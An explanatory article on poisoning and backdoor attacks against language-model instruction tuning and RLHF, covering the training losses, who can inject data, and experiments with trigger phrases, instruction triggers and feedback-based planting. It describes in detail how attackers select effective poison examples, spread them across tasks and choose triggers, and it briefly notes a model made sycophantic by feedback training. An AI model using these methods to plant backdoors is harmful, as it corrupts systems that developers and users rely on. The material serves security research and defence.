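# Poisoning Attacks on Instruction Tuning and RLHF

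## How outside data shapes a model after pretraining

In a poisoning attack on instruction tuning or RLHF, someone tampers with the examples a language model learns from late in its training to change how it behaves. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In pretraining, its developer fits it to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue a passage but answers questions unreliably. The developer then trains it further on much smaller datasets. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses prompts paired with example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

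Much of the data used after pretraining comes from outside the developer's staff, including from contractors, ordinary users, volunteers who publish datasets, and other companies' models. Any of these sources could introduce examples that teach the model to praise a certain brand, for instance. An attacker can often tie the behaviour to a chosen phrase, so that it appears only when someone types that phrase.

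*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first poisoning of a deep neural network to a 2017 image recognition experiment, in which digital stickers added to training pictures of stop signs caused the network to misclassify them. Attackers have more opportunities to poison language models, because these go through several rounds of training on data from different sources. One opportunity is pretraining, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models of very different sizes. But the datasets used after pretraining are far smaller, and they directly affect how the finished model answers.

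### One prompt through the training stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of stages in a single notation, used here with small changes. For example, the prompt $x$ might be "Recommend a pen for lecture notes". An answer is $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$.

In instruction tuning, somebody has already written a good answer, perhaps two sentences in favour of a fine gel pen. The developer adjusts the model to lower the negative log-likelihood of such answers:

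$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $D_{\text{SFT}}$. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.9 adds 0.11. Training therefore raises the probability of each answer in the dataset given its prompt. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true or useful, so training treats bad answers the same way as good ones.

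The next step is to collect preferences. The tuned model answers the pen question twice, once briefly and once with a long digression on the history of ink, and an annotator marks the brief answer as better. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. Most datasets record only which answer the annotator preferred, not how much better they thought it was or why.

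The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network $r(x,y)$ that gives any answer a number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the margin, $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, and turns it into the probability that a person would choose $y^+$, through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

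$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)\right]$$

For one pair, the loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at a margin of 2. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

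With the reward model fixed, the developer returns to the language model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm: the model writes new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

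Here $D$ is a collection of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as instruction tuning left it. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

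Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each of them half the time. A new model that keeps the even split has a divergence of 0, while one that gives the first answer 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. The lower $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the instruction-tuned model to increase its reward, even when the reward model scores answers wrongly.

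Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from the same pairs to a tuned model without a separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the model that best satisfies the PPO goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward as $\beta \log \left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. With $h(x,y)$ as shorthand for $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

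$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\right]\right)\right]$$

At the start the model and its reference are identical, $h$ is 0 for every answer, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. A wrong label thus acts on the language model directly, whereas under PPO it has to pass through the reward model first. (Developers also train on rewards that a program checks automatically, for instance whether code passes its tests, and there no human ranking exists to falsify.)

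### The vocabulary of poisoning

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model's behaviour. In a hypothetical example, the maker of a pen called the Larkwell wants a chatbot to recommend the pen whenever a prompt contains "for my desk". A developer assembles 10,000 instruction examples, 50 of which come from the pen maker. Each of those 50 has the phrase in the prompt and the Larkwell in the answer.

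Those 50 are poison examples, so the poison count is 50 and the poison rate is 0.5%. The phrase is the trigger. If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, meaning it recommends the Larkwell when the phrase is present and otherwise answers as it would have without the poison. To measure the effect, a tester sends 200 new prompts that contain the phrase. If 150 answers recommend the pen, the attack success rate (ASR) is 75%. Some models might name the pen anyway, so a careful experiment repeats the test without the trigger, and on a model that wasn't trained on the poison examples.

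A trigger can be much looser than a fixed phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, whole topics and the language of the prompt among the triggers researchers have used, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. An attacker can also shift the model's behaviour on every prompt without using a trigger, in which case the model is poisoned but has no backdoor.

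The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poison comes from image classification, where each picture carries a label such as "stop sign". Fendley and colleagues call an attack clean-label when a human labeller would judge every altered data point correctly labelled. In instruction tuning, the answer serves as the label. For example, a question about pens with an accurate answer that favours the Larkwell is clean-label poison, while a question about the capital of Peru answered with an advertisement for pens is dirty-label, and anyone who reads the file will notice it.

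A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected answers in an existing preference pair without adding any text. A reader who checks the pair will see the error if one answer was plainly worse, but if the two were close, the flip looks like a difference in taste. Sanderson and colleagues also use "label-flipping" for replacing the answer in an instruction example. Other terms in the literature are similarly loose. Fendley and colleagues complain that "stealthiness" sometimes means that poison is hard to detect and sometimes only that there is little of it.

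Two papers that report the same poison rate may describe attacks that take quite different amounts of work, because the denominator varies. Sanderson and colleagues use an instruction set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and they calculate their SFT poison rate as a share of the 4,500. A rate of 2% therefore means 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set.

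All of this assumes that the attacker only contributes data, while the developer chooses the training method, mixes the poison with the other data and runs the training. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning, and use the term model poisoning when the attacker controls the training procedure, for instance by writing a new loss function, and hands over a finished model. Such an attacker can do more, and filtering the training data doesn't help the victim. Li and colleagues distinguish further between access to the training data, the model's weights, adapters (small add-on files of weights that people share and merge into a model) and a company's fine-tuning interface. From here on, poisoning of instruction tuning and RLHF means attacks that use access to the data alone. However, according to Fendley and colleagues, papers on data poisoning often assume that the attacker also knows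 the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it.

### Who supplies the data, and what each supplier can alter

An attacker can rarely access all of the data, so it matters whether a given supplier writes the prompt, writes the answer, or only ranks answers that others produced.

Publishers of open datasets have the most control over the data they contribute, because whoever assembles and uploads a file decides every field in it. Academic work typically relies on such datasets. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, take 20,000 of their instruction examples from Alpaca, a public collection whose answers an OpenAI model wrote, and their preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection by the AI company Anthropic. Larger collections merge dozens of smaller ones, so a developer may depend on contributors whose names appear nowhere in the final dataset. Zhao and colleagues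 name open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as the points where poison can enter, and add that the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every sample.

Contractors who rank answers have much less control over the data. *POISONBENCH* (2024) identifies preference learning's heavy reliance on crowdsourced annotation as the vulnerability, and *RLHFPoison*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, studies a hostile annotator who moves bad text up the ranking. Such an annotator usually receives the prompt and both answers ready-made, so they cannot plant a new phrase and have to use features that some prompts or answers already have, such as a topic, tone or length. For HH-RLHF, however, the crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and then picked the better of two replies, so they controlled the prompt as well as the ranking.

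A large workforce limits the influence of a lone annotator. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an internal document indicates that some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. If 10,000 contractors each ranked the same number of pairs, one person would control 0.01% of the labels, and 50 would have to act together to control 0.5%. Fewer people could reach that share on a smaller or more specialised project.

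Users also supply data, often without thinking of it that way. The same article notes that consumer plans allow training on conversations unless the user opts out. It also describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies to prompts that users wrote. Other users rate replies themselves with a thumbs up or down.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user can do to a model with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, but can still teach it something new by asking it to choose at random between two statements, one of them the attacker's, and rewarding the attacker's statement when it comes up. The randomness matters because the model has to produce the statement sometimes for the attacker to reward it, but if the model always produced it, training could not make it more likely.

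The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by planting claims about two invented things, one of them an animal called a wag. They trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them poisoned, using a method related to DPO that uses ratings of single answers instead of pairs. They then measured how often, on multiple-choice questions, the model gave the planted claim a higher probability than the alternative. The share was about 5% before training. It rose to 51% after the random-choice attack, in which the attacker doesn't control the answer text, and to 65% when the attacker also appended a question on the topic to each prompt. With full control over the answers, it reached 97%.

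The abstract of a later conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* describes "persistent, system-wide changes" caused by a single unprivileged user. The 2025 experiments support a more modest claim. One user on a service with millions would struggle to supply a tenth of the ratings. The researchers also simulated the honest users with data Zephyr had already been trained on, which they chose because it would barely change the model. Real feedback might change the model more, and in other directions.

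Training data also comes from other models. A model wrote Alpaca's answers, and developers also use models instead of people to rank answers. Contractors sometimes use models against the developer's wishes, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some had lost their work for it. A bias in the helper model, whatever its origin, can then pass into the new model's training data even if nobody has tampered with the dataset.

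| Supplier | Prompt | Answer | Ranking or rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher of an open instruction dataset | Writes it | Writes it | None at this stage |
| Publisher of an open preference dataset | Writes it | Writes both | Sets it |
| Contractor who writes example answers | Usually receives it | Writes it | None at this stage |
| Contractor who ranks answers | Usually receives it | No control | Sets it |
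| User whose conversation the developer reuses | Writes it | Influences it through the prompt | None |
| User who rates replies | Writes it | Influences it through the prompt | Sets it |
| Another model, as writer or judge | Sometimes writes it | Often writes it | Sometimes sets it |

### The record of real-world cases

As of October 2026, no developer or independent investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that someone poisoned the instruction or preference data of a deployed language model. The evidence for such attacks comes from experiments that researchers ran on their own models.

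Claims about data poisoning in the wild are common, but they tend to concern other kinds of attack rather than those on instruction tuning or RLHF. A primer from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), calls poisoning an operational threat and presents four cases as prominent real-world examples. Two are research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on a regression model for doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The third is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked set of more than 180 fake news sites with over 1,900 links in Wikipedia. Its material could reach a chatbot through pretraining or live search, and an answer that repeats it does not show which. The fourth, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is the closest to an attack on instruction tuning or RLHF. In 2016 Twitter users sent it offensive messages, and within 16 hours it was posting similar ones. Tay did learn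 from users, but it long predates RLHF on chatbots, and Microsoft never disclosed the technical weakness behind the episode. INSS also ranks insiders with access to labelling among the most dangerous attackers, though none of its four cases involves one.

Other reports are closer to the subject, but none establishes that a deployed model was poisoned after pretraining. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) argues from the behaviour of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that text from a public code repository had entered its training and weakened its safeguards, but it offers no confirmation from the developer and does not establish which stage of training was involved. An unverified post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, claims that its author put 50 backdoored items among 1,050 code examples on Hugging Face, the main public host for models and datasets, and that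 the file stayed up for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. If true, this suggests that little checking goes on there, but the downloads do not show that the data was used in a deployed model. The activists described in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* target scraped web data, which means pretraining.

The most suggestive testimony about rankings comes from an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several firms and sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. IBTimes Australia quoted the contractor in September 2026, relaying 404 Media's reporting. Deliberately picking the worst answer amounts to a label flip, but the contractor had no particular behaviour in mind, doubted that it made much difference, and named no model that it affected. The account shows that a paid annotator can submit false rankings, perhaps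 for some time, but it does not show a successful attack. There is stronger evidence that ratings can change a deployed model, even without an attack. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that training on user feedback had made a model unacceptably sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree.

The lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance. A backdoor is designed to be invisible to anyone who does not know the trigger, so ordinary use and testing would mostly miss it. Outsiders can seldom inspect the instruction and preference data of commercial models, so they have to guess from behaviour, as in the DeepSeek case. Even inside the company, a malicious ranking looks much like one made by a tired annotator. A developer that does find poison has little reason to announce it. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors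 exchange protected and anonymised reports of AI incidents, so even a well-understood case could circulate among specialists without reaching the public. Patient attackers are even harder to notice. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security vendor, describes corruptions so small and so spread out over time that no single one prompts a review.

The absence of reported attacks is some evidence that crude poisoning has not occurred. Poison that made a popular chatbot behave oddly for everyone would probably be noticed quickly, as happened with Tay. But the absence of reports is very weak evidence against attacks that use a few dozen examples tied to a rare phrase.

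## Instruction examples that plant a trigger phrase

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) developed a way for an attacker who can add a few dozen instruction examples to choose what goes in them. The goal is to make the model classify any text containing a chosen phrase as positive, whatever else the text says. Their usual trigger was "James Bond". If the attack works, the model classifies a review that pans a James Bond film as praise, and a threatening comment that mentions him as harmless.

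Wan and colleagues also wanted the trigger to work on tasks whose training data contained no poison. Instruction-tuned models are useful largely because they apply what they learn on some tasks to others, and the attack exploits that ability. The attacker can insert 50 to 500 examples into a much larger training set, and cannot see the weights of the victim's model but can train a similar model to experiment on.

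### Which examples move the model most

The simplest poison would be sentences that praise James Bond, each with the label "positive". To find something stronger, Wan and colleagues considered a far simpler model than a language model, the linear bag-of-n-grams classifier. An n-gram is a word or a short run of words. The classifier ignores the order of the n-grams in a text. It counts how often each one occurs, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model to turn the sum into a probability:

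$$p(\text{positive}\mid x) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{|V|}x_{|V|}$$

Here $x_i$ is the count of the $i$-th n-gram, $w_i$ is its weight, and $|V|$ is the number of n-grams in the classifier's vocabulary. After ordinary training, "dull" would have a negative weight and "wonderful" a positive one. The trigger is also an n-gram, with count $x_T$ and weight $w_T$. The attacker wants training to make $w_T$ so large that a mention of the trigger outweighs all the negative words around it.

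For an example labelled positive, the loss $L$ is $-\log p$. Training moves each weight a small step against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For the trigger's weight the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{z}} = -\,x_T\,(1-p)$$

The minus sign means that the step raises $w_T$. The step is larger when the trigger occurs more often and when the classifier gives a higher probability, $1-p$, to the wrong label. If a sentence mentions James Bond once and the classifier rates it 92% likely to be positive, the push on $w_T$ is 0.08. If a sentence mentions him three times and the classifier rates it only 22% likely to be positive, the push is 3 × 0.78, or 2.34, about 29 times as much.

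A glowing sentence with a positive label changes the trigger's weight little, because the other words already account for the label. A sentence that looks negative but has a positive label produces a large error, which training reduces by raising the weights of all the n-grams in the sentence, including the trigger. Clean examples later lower the weight of a word like "dull", but few of them contain the trigger, so its weight stays high.

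Wan and colleagues could not compute the best poison directly for a language model with billions of parameters, so they turned the two factors into a score for ranking candidate examples:

$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive}\mid x))$$

The count is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text. The probability comes from the attacker's own instruction-tuned model, which stands in for the victim's. Norm rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Calculating the score requires only the trigger count and the model's output. Li and colleagues describe the attack as dependent on access to gradients, but they use the gradient only to justify the score.

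The paper illustrates the score with four sentences, all labelled positive. The table shows the score calculated for those four alone, and the last column shows how much each would push $w_T$ in a linear classifier with the same probabilities.

| Sentence, in outline | Trigger count | $p$(positive) | Norm(count) | Norm($p$) | $\phi$ | $x_T(1-p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bland characters, but James Bond rescues the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
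| A puzzled remark that names him three times | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| Praise for a classic tale | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| A remark that the new film has all the classic elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last sentence has two mentions, halfway between the lowest count of 1 and the highest of 3, which gives 0.50. Its probability is 0.31 above the lowest, and the range is 0.70, which gives 0.44. The difference is 0.06. An attacker with room for two examples would choose this sentence and the one that names James Bond three times. Wan and colleagues normalised over a whole collection of texts, which would change the numbers but not the order of these four, because each sentence in the ranking has at least as many mentions as the next one down and a lower probability.

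The score can differ from the gradient because it uses subtraction where the gradient uses multiplication. A sentence that repeats the trigger many times but is obviously favourable would get a middling score, even though its effect on the trigger's weight would be close to zero.

For clean-label poison, Wan and colleagues searched only texts labeled positive. A high score meant that the model predicted negative despite the label, and in many such cases the label was wrong. They removed the mislabeled texts by hand, which left mostly faint praise. For dirty-label poison, they could use the most negative texts available and label them positive.

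### From five poisoned datasets to thirteen unseen tasks

Wan and colleagues tested the method on T5, a Google language model, which they trained in the same way as Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model. The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each. Five dealt with sentiment, such as whether a film review is favourable, and five with toxicity, such as whether a comment is insulting. The researchers split the poison examples equally among three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets. With 100 poison examples, each poisoned dataset contained 20, and about 2% of the training set was poisoned. The model was trained on the full data ten times.

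They then tested it on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data, four on sentiment and nine on hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive language. They inserted "James Bond" into negative test inputs only and counted how many the model classified as positive. With 100 dirty-label poison examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the test inputs. With 100 clean-label poison examples the rate was 55.6%, and it rose to 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. The poison did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

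Correct labels therefore make the attack considerably weaker, and quadrupling the amount of poison did not make up the difference. This fits the argument about gradients, because if every label has to be right, the attacker has to use texts that are at least slightly positive, and the model's error on those is smaller.

The attack worked with a negative trigger phrase as well as a neutral one like "James Bond". 100 examples were enough to make the model treat "this talentless actor" as positive. Reversing the attack to make "James Bond" a sign of negativity produced a misclassification rate of 81%.

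It is less clear how much the scoring itself contributed. Wan and colleagues compared it with picking 100 dirty-label examples at random. On the unseen sentiment tasks, random examples worked better, with 83.8% misclassified against 69.2% for the scored ones. On the unseen toxicity tasks, they worked much worse, with 37.7% against 70.7%. Averaged equally over all thirteen tasks, the rates are about 70% for scored examples and 52% for random ones. Scoring therefore helped the poison spread to a different kind of task, but an attacker who cared only about reviews would have done better without it. Wan and colleagues do not explain why the scored examples did so much worse here than in the main result of 92.8%. They do report that results varied between training runs, so small differences between these figures mean little.

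### Making the model fail at any task

All of those tasks require a positive or negative verdict, so one bias can affect them all. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, including answering questions and generating titles. They trained it on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions, and tested it on 119 others from categories absent from the training data.

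No single wrong answer suits every task, so the researchers tried two kinds of poisoned output, a random token and the trigger phrase itself. They then inserted the trigger into ordinary test examples and measured how far the model's scores fell. They scored some tasks by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, and others by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

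Averaged over all the settings tested, repeating the trigger lowered scores by 39.3 points and random outputs lowered them by 20.0. Some of that drop would have occurred without poison, because putting a new name into a passage can make the reference answer wrong. A clean model lost 8.1 points for this reason. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

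The poisoned examples trained the model to repeat "James Bond", but on the unseen tasks it often produced a single character or stopped at once. Its answers to prompts with the trigger averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can break a model's answers across many tasks, but not that they can make it give a particular answer on all of them.

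Wan and colleagues spread a fixed total of 756 poison examples over different numbers of tasks, and found that the number of tasks made a great difference.

| Tasks containing poison | Poison examples per task | Drop in score when the trigger appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean model) | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 on average |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

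When all the poison was in two tasks, the attack had almost no effect on the others, even though each of the two contained hundreds of poison examples. This is likely because the model could fit those examples with a narrow rule, such as "in this translation task, answer James Bond when the text mentions him". When 36 tasks with different instructions and formats all contain poison, the phrase is the main thing the poison examples have in common, so a rule based on the phrase alone fits them best. The results for 18 tasks suggest that the model can learn either rule, depending on chance differences between training runs.

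Spreading poison across many tasks can therefore matter more than using a large number of examples. Five examples per task caused a drop of 38.8 points, almost as large as the drop with more examples. A contributor who supplies one dataset to a large collection controls only one task or a few, and on this evidence could damage those without doing much to the rest. The same contributor might still manage the attack on positive and negative verdicts, where poisoning five related datasets was enough. Larger models were easier to bias towards positive verdicts but harder to break on arbitrary tasks.

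### When the instruction is the trigger

A trigger inside a review competes with the instruction that accompanies it. That instruction, which asks whether the review is positive, also appears in thousands of clean examples with both answers, which teach the model to rely on the review's content. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) avoids this competition by using the instruction itself as the trigger. The attack takes a small number of training examples whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants, and replaces the instruction with another that also suits the task. Because the text and the answer are unchanged, the poison is called clean-label.

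The replacement instruction has to differ from the usual one, or the model will have nothing new to learn from, but it should still look natural. To write it, the researchers showed ChatGPT six examples with wrong labels and asked what instruction might have led someone to answer that way. For film reviews, the result was an ordinary request for an honest opinion.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four datasets: sentiment in film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets, and types of question. They poisoned 1% of each dataset, or 32 to 77 examples. They measured the attack success rate, which is how often the model gave the attacker's answer when it saw the poisoned instruction, counting only test examples where a different answer was correct. On FLAN-T5, another instruction-tuned version of T5, this rate averaged 95.4% across the four datasets, and accuracy with the normal instructions hardly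 changed. The best of five attacks that altered the text instead of the instruction averaged 46.0%.

The researchers also placed similar triggers in different positions, which helps separate the effect of position from that of wording. The table shows average attack success rates across the four datasets, in percent.

| Trigger | In the text | Added to the instruction | As the whole instruction |
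| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare strings of letters | 17.1 | 22.8 | Not tested |
| A fixed, irrelevant sentence | 21.2 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| Biblical style | 17.3 | Not tested | 88.1 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9 | Not tested | 85.8 |

Moving a trigger from the text into the instruction helped a little, and replacing the whole instruction helped far more. The paper claims that every kind of instruction attack consistently beat the attacks on the text, but in its own results, replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym averaged 12.4%, less than any attack on the text.

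Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models rely more on instructions than on the text that follows. A simpler explanation, which may also be part of the answer, lies in the training data. When an attacker adds a word to the usual instruction, the rest of that instruction still points to the normal task. When the attacker replaces the whole instruction, the new one appears in the training set with only one answer, so no example trains the model to respond to it differently.

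The backdoor also appeared on other tasks. The researchers poisoned models on one dataset and tested them on 15 others, including tasks about whether one sentence follows from another and what a pronoun refers to. With the poisoned instruction present, the models often gave the target answer from the original task, even when the new task called for a different set of answers. For example, a model that had learned to answer "yes" about film reviews might answer "yes" to a question about logic. Counting such answers may overstate the effect, since a model may say "yes" to a yes-or-no question even without the trigger.

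Their conclusion that one poisoned task among thousands could affect all the others goes beyond what their experiment tested. They trained each model on a single dataset in which 1% of the examples were poisoned. In a mixture of a thousand tasks of equal size, the same poisoned examples would make up 0.001% of the data, and the results of Wan and colleagues suggest that poison in so few tasks may not spread to the others.

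The attack is also limited in practice because the poisoned instruction has to be in the prompt. An attacker who uses the model directly can type it, but someone trying to get an abusive comment past a moderation system usually controls only the comment, and the system's operator writes the instruction. A trigger in the text is easier to deliver, although it is weaker in these experiments.

### Letting the model choose the trigger word

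In both of these attacks, people or a chatbot thought of the trigger. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, searched for it automatically. Their trigger is a word or two at the end of the input. The search computes the loss for the attacker's target answer, averaged over a batch of prompts, and uses the gradient to estimate roughly which words in the vocabulary would lower that loss most. It then tests a selection of those words on the model, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting trigger nudges the model towards the target answer even before any poisoning, and the poison examples strengthen the link. For film reviews, one such trigger was "options".

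The attacker in Qiang and colleagues' work needs more access than the one in Wan and colleagues', because the search uses the losses and gradients of the victim's model. Qiang and colleagues also use "clean-label" differently, to mean that the inserted text is grammatical and suits its context.

Qiang and colleagues trained four models on 4,000 examples each, 40 (1%) of them poisoned, and compared several kinds of trigger. On film reviews, they tried to make the model always answer "positive". The table shows the share of negative reviews that each model still classified correctly when the trigger was present, so a low number means a successful attack.

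| Model | No poison | Rare string "cf" | Word suggested by ChatGPT | Word found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |

Of the three triggers, only the searched word had any effect on Flan-T5. Its advantage on LLaMA 2 is doubtful. The paper says that its attack caused the largest drops in performance, but the meaningless string "cf" lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's performance more on both sets of film reviews. In sorting spoken requests into 18 subject areas, the word suggested by ChatGPT was slightly more effective than the searched word on both LLaMA 2 models.

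For the larger LLaMA 2 model, the researchers reused the word they had found on the smaller one instead of running a new search. It worked better on the larger model than on the smaller one, which suggests that much of the differences on LLaMA 2 is due to chance. They cite this reuse as evidence that their triggers transfer between models of the same family and between datasets for the same task. In each case, however, they also poisoned the new training set, so the result shows that an attacker can reuse a word without another search but leaves open whether a backdoor planted in one task appears in another.

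### Unseen tasks and newer models

Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues provide most of the evidence that a planted trigger can affect tasks that were not poisoned. This evidence is strongest for simple behaviours. A trigger for "positive" planted in film reviews also worked on threats and insults, and a trigger for "yes" also worked on questions about logic. On tasks with open-ended answers, the trigger mostly produced broken output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their poison came from classification tasks and that longer, free-form answers need more study.

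These experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier, most of them small by current standards. The largest was LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues poisoned both the pretrained version and the chat version, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. The attack success rate was lower on the chat version on all three datasets they report: 76.3% versus 96.5% on film reviews, 72.2% versus 84.4% on tweets, and 45.6% versus 83.3% on hate speech. They conclude that RLHF might mitigate backdoors, but they poisoned the chat model after RLHF, whereas developers normally do instruction tuning first. The experiment therefore shows that a model is harder to poison after RLHF, but it did not test whether RLHF removes an existing backdoor.

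In 2026, Li and colleagues found evidence that small current models still pick up triggers easily. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, they poisoned 1% of the instruction data so that the models would add a fixed, harmless line of code to answers about Python. The line appeared in 64% to 72% of those answers, and in no more than 1.5% of answers about comparable topics. Their instruction-poisoning tests used three attacks published after Wan and colleagues' paper and did not check whether poison in some tasks affects unrelated ones.

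Li and colleagues did examine a related question, whether a backdoor spreads between languages. In earlier experiments that they review, poisoning the data in one or two languages also planted the backdoor in others, and on GPT-4o, poisoning a single language activated it in dozens. When they repeated such an attack in a simplified form on their small models, the backdoor did not spread to other languages at all. Larger models may connect languages more closely, which would help a trigger spread, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so size may not fully explain the different results.

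However, *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning, reports that these backdoors transfer poorly between tasks, datasets and models, and that a backdoor planted in one family of models rarely works in another. The finding about tasks concerns a type of attack that the survey contrasts with the kind Wan and colleagues studied. Poor transfer between model families matters less for data poisoning than it might seem, because developers who train on the same poisoned dataset each plant the backdoor in their own model, so the attacker does not have to move it from one to another.

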